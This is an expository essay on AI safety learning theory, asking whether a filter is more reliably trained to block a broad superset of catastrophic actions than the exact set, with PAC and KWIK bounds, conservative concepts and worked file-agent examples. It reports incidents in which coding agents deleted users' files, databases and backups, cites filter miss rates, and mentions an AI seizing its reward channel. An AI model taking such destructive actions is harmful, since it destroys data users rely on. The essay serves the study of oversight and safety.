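# Why a coarse superset of catastrophic actions is easier to learn reliably than the exact set

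## Catastrophic actions and the wider set drawn around them

In AI safety, a catastrophic action is one so harmful that even a single instance is unacceptable. Ordinary machine learning handles such actions badly because even a learner that is almost always right is sometimes wrong. Designers who want an AI system never to take a catastrophic action can train the system, or a separate filter that checks its actions, to avoid exactly the catastrophic set, C. Or they can train it to avoid a coarse superset, S, a wider class of actions that is easier to describe and is meant to contain all of C. Avoiding S also rules out some harmless actions, which make up the overshoot. Designers hope that S will still be easier to learn reliably, because it may take fewer examples than C and a rule for S may fail less often on rare or unfamiliar cases.

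### Learning a set from examples

A learner receives a list of actions, each labeled forbidden or allowed. The actions come from some source, such as the log of an agent's past work, and the training distribution is the probability that the source yields each kind of action. If the agent reads a thousand files for every one it deletes, the examples will contain reads and deletions in roughly that proportion. From the examples, the learner picks a rule, a function h that returns "block" or "allow" for any action, including actions not on the list. It picks this rule from a hypothesis class, the set of rules available to it, such as every rule of the form "block any command that contains one of these words" or every function that a neural network of a certain size can compute. A larger class is more likely to contain a good rule, but it also contains more bad rules that agree with every example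 on the list.

The rule h errs when it allows a catastrophic action (a miss) or blocks a harmless one (a false alarm). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports error rates for a filter on the AI company's programming agent, Claude Code. A quick first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of a small set of 52 dangerous ones. When a second stage reconsidered the actions the first had flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

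### Christiano's model and Hubinger's predicate

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalized the problem of avoiding catastrophes in 2016. An agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript, which records what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the designers can consult an oracle, which judges whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle can be a person. For a system that could do harm in ways that look innocent, Christiano wanted a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. The designers can also show the oracle invented transcripts, so training against catastrophes can begin before the agent has done anything. Once the agent is at work, there is no time to consult the oracle. If a real episode then produces a catastrophic transcript, the learner has failed, regardless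 of how much reward it had collected. The probability of such a failure and the total reward if none occurs together describe the learner's performance.

On this model, a transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, so that the designers can fairly expect it to handle them. Christiano also made the strong assumption that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. This assumption is false if the oracle looks only at outcomes, because an unrestricted environment can itself destroy the data however well the agent behaves. The designers must either limit what the environment may do or have the oracle judge the agent's decision. The second option is a good reason to treat C as a set of actions rather than a set of bad events.

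With unlimited calls to the oracle, a trainer could solve the problem by searching every possible environment before each episode for one in which the current agent produces a catastrophic transcript, adding that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating until the search finds nothing. This converges for a competent learner, but the search takes exponential time. Adversarial training replaces the search with a second learner, the adversary, which acts as the environment and wins whenever the transcript is catastrophic. The adversary can miss failures that later occur in the real world. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) on a system meant to keep injuries out of generated text.

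Christiano hoped that crude rules could still be enough to avoid catastrophe. Designers can put a very wide safety margin around the behaviour they intend, so the learner only has to satisfy some easy property on every input rather than match a complicated boundary everywhere. The claim about S and C is a version of that hope. One critic replied that in a large task, avoiding catastrophe is not a separate, bounded part of the problem, because many small decisions that are each tolerable alone can be catastrophic in combination. A set of single actions cannot represent that kind of harm, so the claim, even if true, does not cover it.

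Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) proposes that designers choose a predicate, "acceptable", and train the model never to violate it, instead of training directly against catastrophe. Hubinger took two conditions on this choice from Christiano. The first is that designers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, which requires the unacceptable actions to include the catastrophic ones. The second is that demanding acceptable behaviour everywhere must not make a hard problem much harder, which limits how far the unacceptable set can extend beyond the catastrophic actions and how hard it can be to learn. Hubinger's candidates for the predicate include not deceiving the overseers and staying open to correction.

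Acceptability in this sense is a low bar. A model that does nothing interesting passes, and so does one that makes an honest mistake. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said that most often the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that names the user's home directory, and had deleted the home directory by an honest mistake. If his description is right, the deletion is acceptable under Hubinger's predicate, though the owner of the files may well call it a catastrophe. Hubinger's first condition therefore holds only where honest mistakes cannot do catastrophic harm, and they can when an agent has full access to somebody's disk.

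The easiest way to use the predicate is to add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the training loss. Hubinger warned that this ensures acceptable behaviour only on average, and only while the cases in deployment resemble those in training. Even with that resemblance, the guarantee is weak. Suppose that every step has the same unknown chance of unacceptable behaviour, that the designers initially consider all values of that chance equally likely, and that n training steps pass without a failure. The probability of at least one failure in the next m steps is then m/(m + n + 1). After a million training steps without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the first million steps of deployment is about one half.

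### An agent that works with files

Suppose an agent works with the files on somebody's computer. Let C be the actions that destroy somebody's data beyond recovery, and let S be the actions that delete or overwrite any file the agent did not create in this task. Suppose also that out of 1,000,000 actions, 10 are in C and 10,000 are in S, and assume for now that all 10 catastrophic actions are in S. The overshoot is then 9,990 actions. If a filter has learned S perfectly, one in every 1,000 actions it blocks is catastrophic. It has no misses, and it raises false alarms on just under 1% of the harmless actions.

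Examples of C are hard to label because the label depends on facts that can't be seen in the action itself, most obviously whether a copy of the data survives. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev had Claude Code manage his websites through Terraform, a tool that builds and removes whole server setups. A "destroy" operation removed a database with two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, so the action was outside C, but Grigorev could not have known that when the database was deleted.

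TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (2026) reports a case that probably belongs in C. An agent deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the stored history that the version-control program Git could have used to restore them. The developer seems to have had no remote copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) reports a partial loss, in which the developer recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and similar traces. It is unclear from the definition of C whether a partial loss like this counts as "beyond recovery".

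Ownership and consent make actions even harder to label. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have belonged to someone else. In most of the misses the company examined, the filter correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced overwrite of shared history, but misjudged whether the user's words amounted to permission. The right label can also depend on later use, since deleting a folder of old results may be harmless unless an auditor later asks for it.

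S requires none of this knowledge. A program that keeps a list of the files the agent has created in the task can decide membership by looking up each file that an action touches. Developers already write rules of roughly this kind:

- Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes the default rules of Anthropic's filter, which let the agent delete local files within the project but make an exception for "irreversible destruction of pre-existing files". The word "pre-existing" is close to the test in S, while "irreversible" belongs to C, so the rule falls somewhere between them.
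- Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the filter's targets more broadly, as actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.
- OpenAI went about it through training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. Nobody had to judge whether a lost edit would have been recoverable.

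Even a simple rule can be awkward to apply. The agent deleted the 48,218 files while clearing out a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another place on the disk. It followed the junctions into the live files. The deletion was clearly in S, since the agent had not created those files, but a filter could not have detected this from the text of the command alone. It would also have had to work out where each junction led.

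How far S overshoots also depends on the agent's job. S might plausibly forbid one action in a hundred for an agent that mostly reads files and writes new ones. It would forbid much of a programming agent's work, because editing source code means overwriting existing files. Anthropic's filter allows edits inside the project without checking them, on the grounds that version control makes them reviewable.

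A more serious problem is that S, as worded, does not contain all of C. Suppose the agent encrypts an archive for a user, the user removes the original, and the agent then deletes the key, a file it created itself in the same task. The archive is still intact on the disk, but nobody can ever read it, so deleting the key is in C but outside S. Grigorev's database is a similar case, since a command to a cloud provider can remove data without deleting any ordinary file on the machine where the agent runs. Designers can widen S to cover keys, databases and rented servers, but each addition lengthens the description and may enlarge the overshoot. If one of the ten catastrophic actions falls outside the original S, a filter that has learned S perfectly still misses 10% of C. The counts of 10 and 10,000 apply only when S contains all of C.

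### The five premises

The claim that S is easier to learn reliably than C combines five premises, and some of them can hold while others fail.

1. A simpler superset exists. Some set contains every catastrophic action, has a shorter description than C in the features that the learner uses, and leaves the agent enough freedom to do its job. In the example, the question "did the agent create this file?" has to stand in for all the questions about backups, owners and later use, and none of the ten catastrophic actions may escape it.

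2. Simple rules need fewer examples. The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. The premise is that this number falls when the learner chooses from a smaller or simpler hypothesis class, for instance one whose rules consult only who created a file.

3. A gap gives margin. Between the clearly catastrophic and the clearly acceptable lie actions for which the designers would accept either verdict, such as overwriting a saved copy of a web page. These actions form the gap. A learner that may draw its boundary anywhere in the gap can keep it well away from the nearest examples on both sides. The margin is that distance, measured in the learner's own features, and there are theorems that tie it to the number of examples needed.

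4. Slack protects under distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the actions in the training data and those that come up in use, as when an agent trained on laptops starts to manage cloud storage. The boundary that the learner drew may then be in the wrong place. Because S extends well beyond C, the premise runs, the boundary can be wrong by some distance before it exposes a catastrophic action.

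5. The region learned is the region intended. A learner receives labels without the reasons for them. If every forbidden example in training happens to use the same delete command, the rule "block that command" fits the labels as well as S does, and it allows an overwrite that destroys the only copy of a file. Drift is the difference between the region that a system has learned to avoid and the one its designers meant. This premise requires drift to be small, at least in the places where catastrophic actions lie.

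## Three ways to draw a wider set

Designers can get a filter to block more than C in three ways. They can train it on data labeled by a broader category, such as S. They can train it to score how likely each action is to be in C, and have it block every action that scores above a low threshold. Or they can collect actions they approve of and permit only actions that resemble them. All three methods accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but they need different data and let different catastrophic actions through.

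### Broad labels and low thresholds

With broad labels, a program can mark every action in the file agent's log that belongs to S. Under the proportions assumed earlier, it marks about 5,000 actions in a log of 500,000, with almost no effort. The trained filter blocks roughly S, so it misses the catastrophic actions that S leaves out. For instance, the program marks the deletion of the agent's own encryption key as allowed, and training on a larger log would only make the filter more likely to allow such deletions.

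One way to draw a wider set is to use a low threshold. The filter learns to estimate the probability that an action is in C, and the designers choose the score above which it blocks. Training it requires labels for C itself, so somebody has to find the five or so catastrophic actions in the log and check that no copy of the data survived. If the log contained the deletion of a key, that action would at least get the right label with this method. Lowering the threshold blocks more actions, but only those with the next-highest scores.

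To see what this can leave out, suppose a simple filter sorts every action into one of three groups. Its score for a group is the share of that group's logged actions that were catastrophic. "Existing" files are those the agent did not create.

| Group | Actions in the log | In C | In S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes an existing file | 2,000 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Overwrites an existing file | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
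| Everything else | 495,000 | 0 | 0 |

Overwriting an existing file can also be catastrophic, but this log happens to contain no such case. If one catastrophe in five is an overwrite, about a third of logs with five catastrophes will contain no catastrophic overwrites. The score is 0.25% for deletions and zero for both overwrites and the 495,000 other actions, so any threshold below 0.25% blocks the deletions, but no threshold blocks the overwrites without also blocking everything else. If the designers train the same filter on the labels for S instead, it blocks both deletions and overwrites, including catastrophic overwrites, even though the log contained none. Training on the broader category changes how the filter ranks actions, while lowering the threshold only moves the cutoff along the existing ranking, so it can't separate catastrophic actions from harmless ones with the same score.

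Laplace's rule of succession gives a more careful score by adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary harmless action to each group. The score is then 1 in 3,002 for overwrites and 1 in 495,002 for everything else. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 now blocks the overwrites, because the log contains fewer of them. This works only if the score rises when the filter has little data, and neural networks do not behave this way by default. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls them notoriously overconfident.

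Broad labels can also miss some kinds of action. If the log contained no overwrites, the filter would learn nothing about them from the labels for S. But that is much less likely than a log with no catastrophic overwrites, since ordinary overwrites are thousands of times more common in this example.

### Permitting only what resembles approved actions

The remaining procedure needs no examples of catastrophe. Designers collect actions they approve of, such as reading project files, writing new ones and clearing out temporary folders, and the filter blocks anything not close to one of these. It would probably block deleting an encryption key, which S misses, as long as no approved action closely resembles it. It would also block the first harmless use of any new tool.

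Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called a permitted set of this kind a conservative concept, meaning a rule that is fairly simple and, among such rules, permits as little as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the technical explanation website Arbital, introduces the idea with a guessing game. Somebody has a numerical concept in mind and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also permits −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is nearly as simple and permits far less. "Primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and narrower still. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is as narrow as possible, but it isn't simple, and it never permits anything new.

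Narrowing the set of permitted actions widens the set of forbidden ones. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 100, permitting "all odd numbers" forbids 50, permitting "odd numbers from 3 to 19" forbids 91, and permitting "primes from 3 to 19" forbids 93. Adding the word "not" to the description of a permitted set is enough to describe the forbidden set. A conservative concept of acceptable action therefore gives designers a coarse superset of C, provided that no catastrophic action is in the permitted set.

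Yudkowsky's main example is the burrito problem, in which an AI system has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five burritos and five negative examples. A learner that looks for the simplest rule separating the two groups will leave out "and not poisonous", because it makes the rule longer, unless one of the negative examples is a poisoned burrito that the shorter rule would accept. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may teach the system to avoid botulinum but not ricin, and adding one with ricin may still leave out radioactive iodine, so the designers would have to think of every poison. With a conservative concept, they hope to rely on the positive examples instead. None of the five burritos was poisonous, so a narrow rule around them may exclude poisons that nobody thought of.

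The rule must not be too narrow either. Taylor and colleagues imagined showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If its concept covers only the exact objects it has seen, it can't make a new screwdriver. If its concept is as simple as possible, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheap to make. Taylor and colleagues admitted that it was unclear what counts as a reasonable concept between these extremes, or whether "conservative concepts" are a natural category.

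Actions also have to be compared by what they do. Two burritos can look the same in a photograph even if only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky proposes that the system draw its boundary around the causes of its observations. A filter that compared only the text of commands might well have permitted the deletion of the 48,218 live files, because the command could have looked like dozens of approved ones.

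### Objections to conservative concepts

One comment on the Arbital page suggests that a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with a heavy penalty on false positives. A "positive" here is a permitted action, so a false positive is a miss. The comment proposes minimizing

100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity),

where λ sets how much simplicity counts. A reply on the same page objects that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty lies in training data that may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about.

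The guessing game supports the reply. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so the first two terms are zero whatever their weights, and the complexity term then favours it over every narrower rule. A conservative learner needs another term that counts how much a rule permits among unlabelled things. The heavy penalty on its own amounts to a low threshold. If a miss is penalised 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to block whenever the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 101, and how well that works depends on how accurately the probability is estimated.

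Christiano (2016) asked which of two problems conservatism was supposed to solve. In the first, designers give the AI only examples and hope it will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intend. Christiano felt hopeless about solving this problem. In the second, designers have a judge, a process they can actually run, and define a burrito as whatever the judge would accept given enough time. The AI then only has to avoid mistakes about the judge's verdict. Christiano argued that this problem needs no separate work on conservatism, because a learner that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can use it to make definite burritos and collect a high reward.

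Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could build such a judge, because the AI might seize control of the channel that delivers the reward, or use a poison the judge's builders did not know about. Christiano answered that a judge that checks only 1% of cases could use 50 times the resources of the burrito maker, and so might be more capable. He also said that the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

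For the file agent, a short program can judge S, but nobody can reliably judge C. Broad labels therefore move the designers from Christiano's hopeless case towards his hopeful one, though S includes some harmless actions and may miss some catastrophic ones. His argument about reward is weaker than it looks for catastrophes, because a learner can earn almost all the available reward and still make one catastrophic mistake.

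In an earlier comment, Christiano proposed that the AI consider many hypotheses about what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be one. Yudkowsky was not sure that the result would be conservative. If the examples contrast fresh burritos with stale ones, the "most probable" burrito may be one with no trace of staleness, or something even further in the same direction.

Yudkowsky had a similar worry about his own proposal. A simple, narrow concept may still include a few dangerous instances, and a system that searches hard for the best instance by some other criterion may find them. Suppose one permitted action in a million is catastrophic. An agent that picks permitted actions at random has about a 0.1% chance of hitting it in a thousand tries. But if the catastrophic action is wiping somebody's archive, and that frees the most disk space, an agent searching for the permitted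 action that frees the most space will pick it on the first try. Arbital's page suggests having the system flag unusual steps for a user to check, or defining "conservative" to exclude an action that is the only permitted one with the special property the system is searching for. The page acknowledges that users are imperfect checkers and that the definition might cause strange self-reference problems, because any event the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it.

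### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Conservative concepts are formally related to "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a setting in which inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then observes the correct answer, sometimes with noise. The run fails if the learner gives even one wrong answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of times the learner outputs "I don't know" must also stay below a fixed bound.

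If the hypothesis class H is finite and there is no noise, the learner can keep every rule that agrees with the answers so far. It gives a verdict on a new input when all the remaining rules agree, and asks when they disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 times. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) illustrates this with four positive and four negative points on a plane. Many boundaries separate the two groups, and a new point is ambiguous if it falls on different sides of different boundaries.

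In the guessing game, suppose the learner still considers "all odd numbers", "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19". It answers "yes" to 7 and "no" to 8 because the rules agree, and asks about 9 and 21 because they disagree. The numbers it accepts without asking are exactly the primes from 3 to 19. Taylor and colleagues suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of such unambiguously positive cases. A filter with nobody to ask can block whenever the rules disagree. How far the learner generalizes depends on which rules it considers. If it also considers "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", it has to ask about 7 as well.

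A learner that never guesses may need to ask a very large number of questions. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers a class in which exactly one of 2^n possible inputs is positive, which here means catastrophic. The learner must ask about each new action until it finds the catastrophic one, which can take 2^n − 1 questions, or more than a million when n is 20. If it may make one mistake, it needs no questions, because it can allow everything until it is wrong, but that mistake is the catastrophe. With 100 candidate rules for a broader set, one of them correct, a learner that never guesses would need at most 99 questions.

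KWIK learning also assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses. MIRI's talk calls this unrealistic because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the actual universe does not. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the assumption, but Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

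Ambiguity identification is the broader problem of detecting when the training data fit more than one concept. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, and the network had learned to detect brightness. No threshold on its score would help, because a Soviet tank on a dark day scores like an American one. Requesting labels for borderline cases may not help either. As *identifying ambiguous inductions* explains, a system that assumes the concept is brightness will request labels for pictures of medium brightness and learn only where to put the cutoff. It needs to identify "tank type" as another plausible concept, and then request a label for a Soviet tank under clouds.

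The later paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, in a setting where what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The agent takes an action without asking only if the mentor has already chosen it in a sufficiently similar situation. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that standard online methods can learn, the agent's extra risk of ever causing a catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero over time, and so does the share of situations in which it asks. Without this restriction on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks in a share of situations that goes to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

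The guarantee takes effect slowly. When ten features describe a situation, the bound on the extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/21), where T is the number of steps, so halving it takes about two million times as many steps. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^(41/42), which is about 720,000 for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. These are upper bounds, and a real agent might do much better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where actions have permanent effects.

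*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor. Its agent can either abstain and receive a reward of zero, or act and receive a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily negative. The agent acts only when an input is within a trusted region around familiar inputs and the evidence does not already show that acting is harmful. This caution is necessary because an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot safely find out whether acting would help, so the best it can do is abstain every time.

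## How many examples a simpler rule needs

Most filters learn from a fixed log of labelled actions and cannot request labels for other actions during training, so their designers have to decide how long the log should be. The usual framework for this is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designers choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and an acceptable probability, δ, that the filter will exceed it. They then calculate the sample complexity, which is the number of labelled examples needed to meet those limits.

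### The bound for a finite class

Suppose the hypothesis class H is finite, some rule in H fits all the labels, and the learner returns any rule that fits the log. Suppose also that logged and future actions come independently from the same source. Zhou and Cervantes (2016), in *Computational Learning Theory*, derive the number of examples the learner needs as follows.

1. Take one bad rule, meaning a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of actions. The chance that it agrees with the label of one random action is less than 1 − ε.
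2. The examples are independent, so the chance that the bad rule agrees with all m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m.
3. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole log is less than |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, every bad rule has probably disagreed with the log somewhere, so any rule that still fits is probably good.

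To compare S with C, suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe each of the file agent's actions, and one of them is whether the action deletes or overwrites a file the agent did not create. S is then one of 100 rules that test a single feature, and ln 100 is about 4.6. Suppose C needs ten clauses of three conditions (literals) each, and the rule blocks any action that meets all three conditions of at least one clause. One clause might be "deletes a file, the file is outside version control, and no backup exists". There are about 1.29 million possible clauses, and the natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose ten of them is about 126.

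At ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 examples suffice for the one-feature class and about 130,000 for the ten-clause class, or 14 times as many.

The bound depends on the size of the class, not on the simplicity of the chosen rule. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that a class of three extremely complicated rules is still small. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that classic results of this kind give no reason to prefer the simpler of two rules that fit the data equally well. Simplicity is connected to class size because fewer than 2^(b+1) rules have a description of b bits or less, so a learner that considers only those rules has a small class. At ε = 0.001, each extra bit adds about 693 examples to the bound. A simple target therefore reduces the number of examples needed only if the learner restricts itself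 to simple rules, or at least favours them.

The size of the class also matters when the examples are not independent. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) describes a learner that predicts each label by a majority vote of the rules that have been right on every example so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the examples. The limit is 6 mistakes for the one-feature class and 181 for the ten-clause class, though any of these mistakes could be a miss.

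### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Many classes are infinite, such as all rules of the form "block any action that touches more than t megabytes". The finite-class bound does not apply to them, but most of their rules differ very little. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied a class's labellings can be. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

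The megabyte rule has VC dimension 1, because a suitable t can block or allow any single action, but no t blocks a small action while allowing a larger one. Zhou and Cervantes show that intervals on a line have dimension 2, half-planes 3 and upright rectangles 4. For linear rules the dimension grows with the number of features, although bounds based on margin can avoid this dependence. A class of rules with few parameters can still have a high dimension. Sterkenburg gives the example of sine curves with one adjustable frequency, which have infinite VC dimension because a fast enough wave can fit any labels.

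If a class has VC dimension d, a learner that returns any rule fitting the log needs at most a constant times (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The textbook version of this bound has large constants. For the one-feature class, which has dimension 6, it gives hundreds of thousands of examples, while the finite-class bound gives 9,200.

### What the lower bounds add

Each of these numbers of examples is sufficient, but a learner may need fewer. Langford (2005) proved that nobody can improve the finite-class bound without using extra information, but extra information is often available. For example, if two features almost always agree, the bound counts two rules where there is effectively one. The ratio of 14 therefore compares two guarantees, and the ratio of the examples a learner needs may be different.

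Lower bounds can show whether the more complicated class is harder to learn. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case. Their proof uses one very common input and d − 1 rare ones that together make up a fraction 8ε of the data. With too few examples, at least half of the rare inputs never appear in what the learner sees. The class allows any labeling of these unseen inputs, so the learner can only guess, and it gets half of them wrong on average.

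A construction by Littlestone shows that the ten-clause class has a VC dimension of at least 120, so this bound comes to about 3,700 examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) states an older bound, ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), which gives 4,600 examples for both classes. At these settings, the two lower bounds do not show that either class needs more examples than the other.

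Ehrenfeucht and colleagues mention a variant of the bound that does separate the two classes. With fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples, where e is about 2.718, any learner has an expected error of at least ε in the worst case. For the ten-clause class, that is about 21,900 examples. For the one-feature class, the finite-class argument gives an expected error of at most (ln|H| + 1)/m, so 5,600 examples are enough. The ten-clause class therefore needs about four times as many in the worst case, whatever the learning method. Hanneke later constructed a learner that needs only about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the general lower bounds up to constant factors. The learner takes a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data.

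The saving may be larger if designers also want retraining on fresh data to produce the same rule, for instance so that an audit of one filter still applies to the next. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) proves that, for some classes, the number of examples this requires grows as (ln|H|)^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. ln|H| is 27 times larger for the ten-clause class than for the one-feature class, so (ln|H|)^1.5 is about 140 times larger.

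### Large supersets are usually not simple

S is not easier to learn than C simply because it is larger, since almost every superset of C is vastly more complex than C. Among the file agent's million actions, C has 2^999,990 supersets, one for every choice of harmless actions to add. Fewer than one in a thousand of them can have a description shorter than 999,980 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short. C can be described in about 178 bits by listing the ten catastrophic actions.

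The simplest superset is the set of all actions. A class that contains only this rule needs no examples, but a filter that uses it blocks everything the agent tries to do. Designers want the set with the shortest description among all sets that contain C and have an overshoot of at most b, where b is the largest share of actions they are willing to block unnecessarily. Raising b can only make that description shorter or leave its length unchanged.

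| What the filter blocks | Bits to pick the rule from its class | Examples that suffice | Harmless actions blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 999,990 |
| S (one feature) | 6.6 | 9,200 | 9,990 |
| C (ten clauses) | 181 | 130,000 | 0 |

If S contains all of C, it is a good choice for designers who can accept an overshoot of 1%. If they can accept only 0.1%, they need a set between S and C, and nothing so far implies that a simple one exists.

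### The Kolmogorov structure function

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a formal version of this trade-off in 1974, for a single string of data x. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define it as

h_x(α) = min { log₂|A| : x ∈ A, K(A) ≤ α },

where K(A), the Kolmogorov complexity of the set A, is the length in bits of the shortest program that lists its members. The function gives the size of the smallest set that contains x and has a description of at most α bits. When α is close to zero, the best available set is roughly "all strings of this length". When α reaches the complexity of x itself, the set that contains only x becomes available and the function drops to zero.

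In between, each extra bit of description shrinks the set by at least half, because one bit is enough to specify which half x is in. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, within these limits and up to small logarithmic terms, the function can have any shape. For some strings each bit only halves the set, while for others a slightly longer description makes it enormously smaller.

The designers' version replaces x with the whole of C and gives the size of the smallest superset at each level of complexity. If the ten catastrophic actions were scattered at random among the million, a random set of 10,000 actions would contain all ten with a probability of about 1 in 10^20. The designers would therefore need about 10^20 candidate sets before one was likely to contain all ten, and specifying one of them would take 66 bits. Specifying S takes 6.6 bits. This is possible only because the catastrophic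 actions have something in common that one of the features happens to record, so the saving depends on the features as well as on C.

*Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning* (Milovanov, 2015) extends Kolmogorov's approach to several examples drawn from an unknown set. With l examples, a good set A has a small K(A) + l log₂|A|, the number of bits needed to describe the set and then pick out each example within it. With the table's bit counts in place of true Kolmogorov complexity, ten catastrophic examples take about 199 bits under "everything", 140 under S and 214 under C, so S is the best of these explanations. From 18 examples on, C takes fewer bits than S. The criterion has no term for the harm of a miss, so a learner that followed it would give up the overshoot as soon as it had enough data, even if the designers wanted to keep it as protection.

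Nobody can compute the structure function in general. A program can keep finding shorter descriptions, but it can't confirm that it has found the shortest. Designers can therefore prove that a simple superset exists by writing one down, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Objection: exact labels count against the wide rule

The figure of 9,200 examples assumes that the labels mark S. If they mark C instead, S has an error rate of about 1% because it also blocks actions outside C, while blocking nothing is wrong on only 10 actions in a million. A learner that minimizes average error will therefore prefer a feature that is almost never present, and more data will only strengthen this preference. Penalizing misses more heavily can reverse it, but S beats blocking nothing only if a miss counts more than 999 times as much as a false alarm.

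Learning also takes more examples when no rule in the class fits the labels. The sufficient number in Zhou and Cervantes's notes becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), which is about 4.6 million for the one-feature class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it helps if the labels come from a fixed rule, without randomness. If no two rules in the class disagree on more than K inputs, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε again, but with a factor of up to about K^(1/3). If K is infinite, it grows as 1/ε² even without randomness. The improvement doesn't help here, because two single-feature rules over 100 features can disagree on 2^99 inputs, which has a cube root of over 8 billion. Learning is harder still if the features leave out whether a backup survives, because actions that look identical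 can then have different exact labels.

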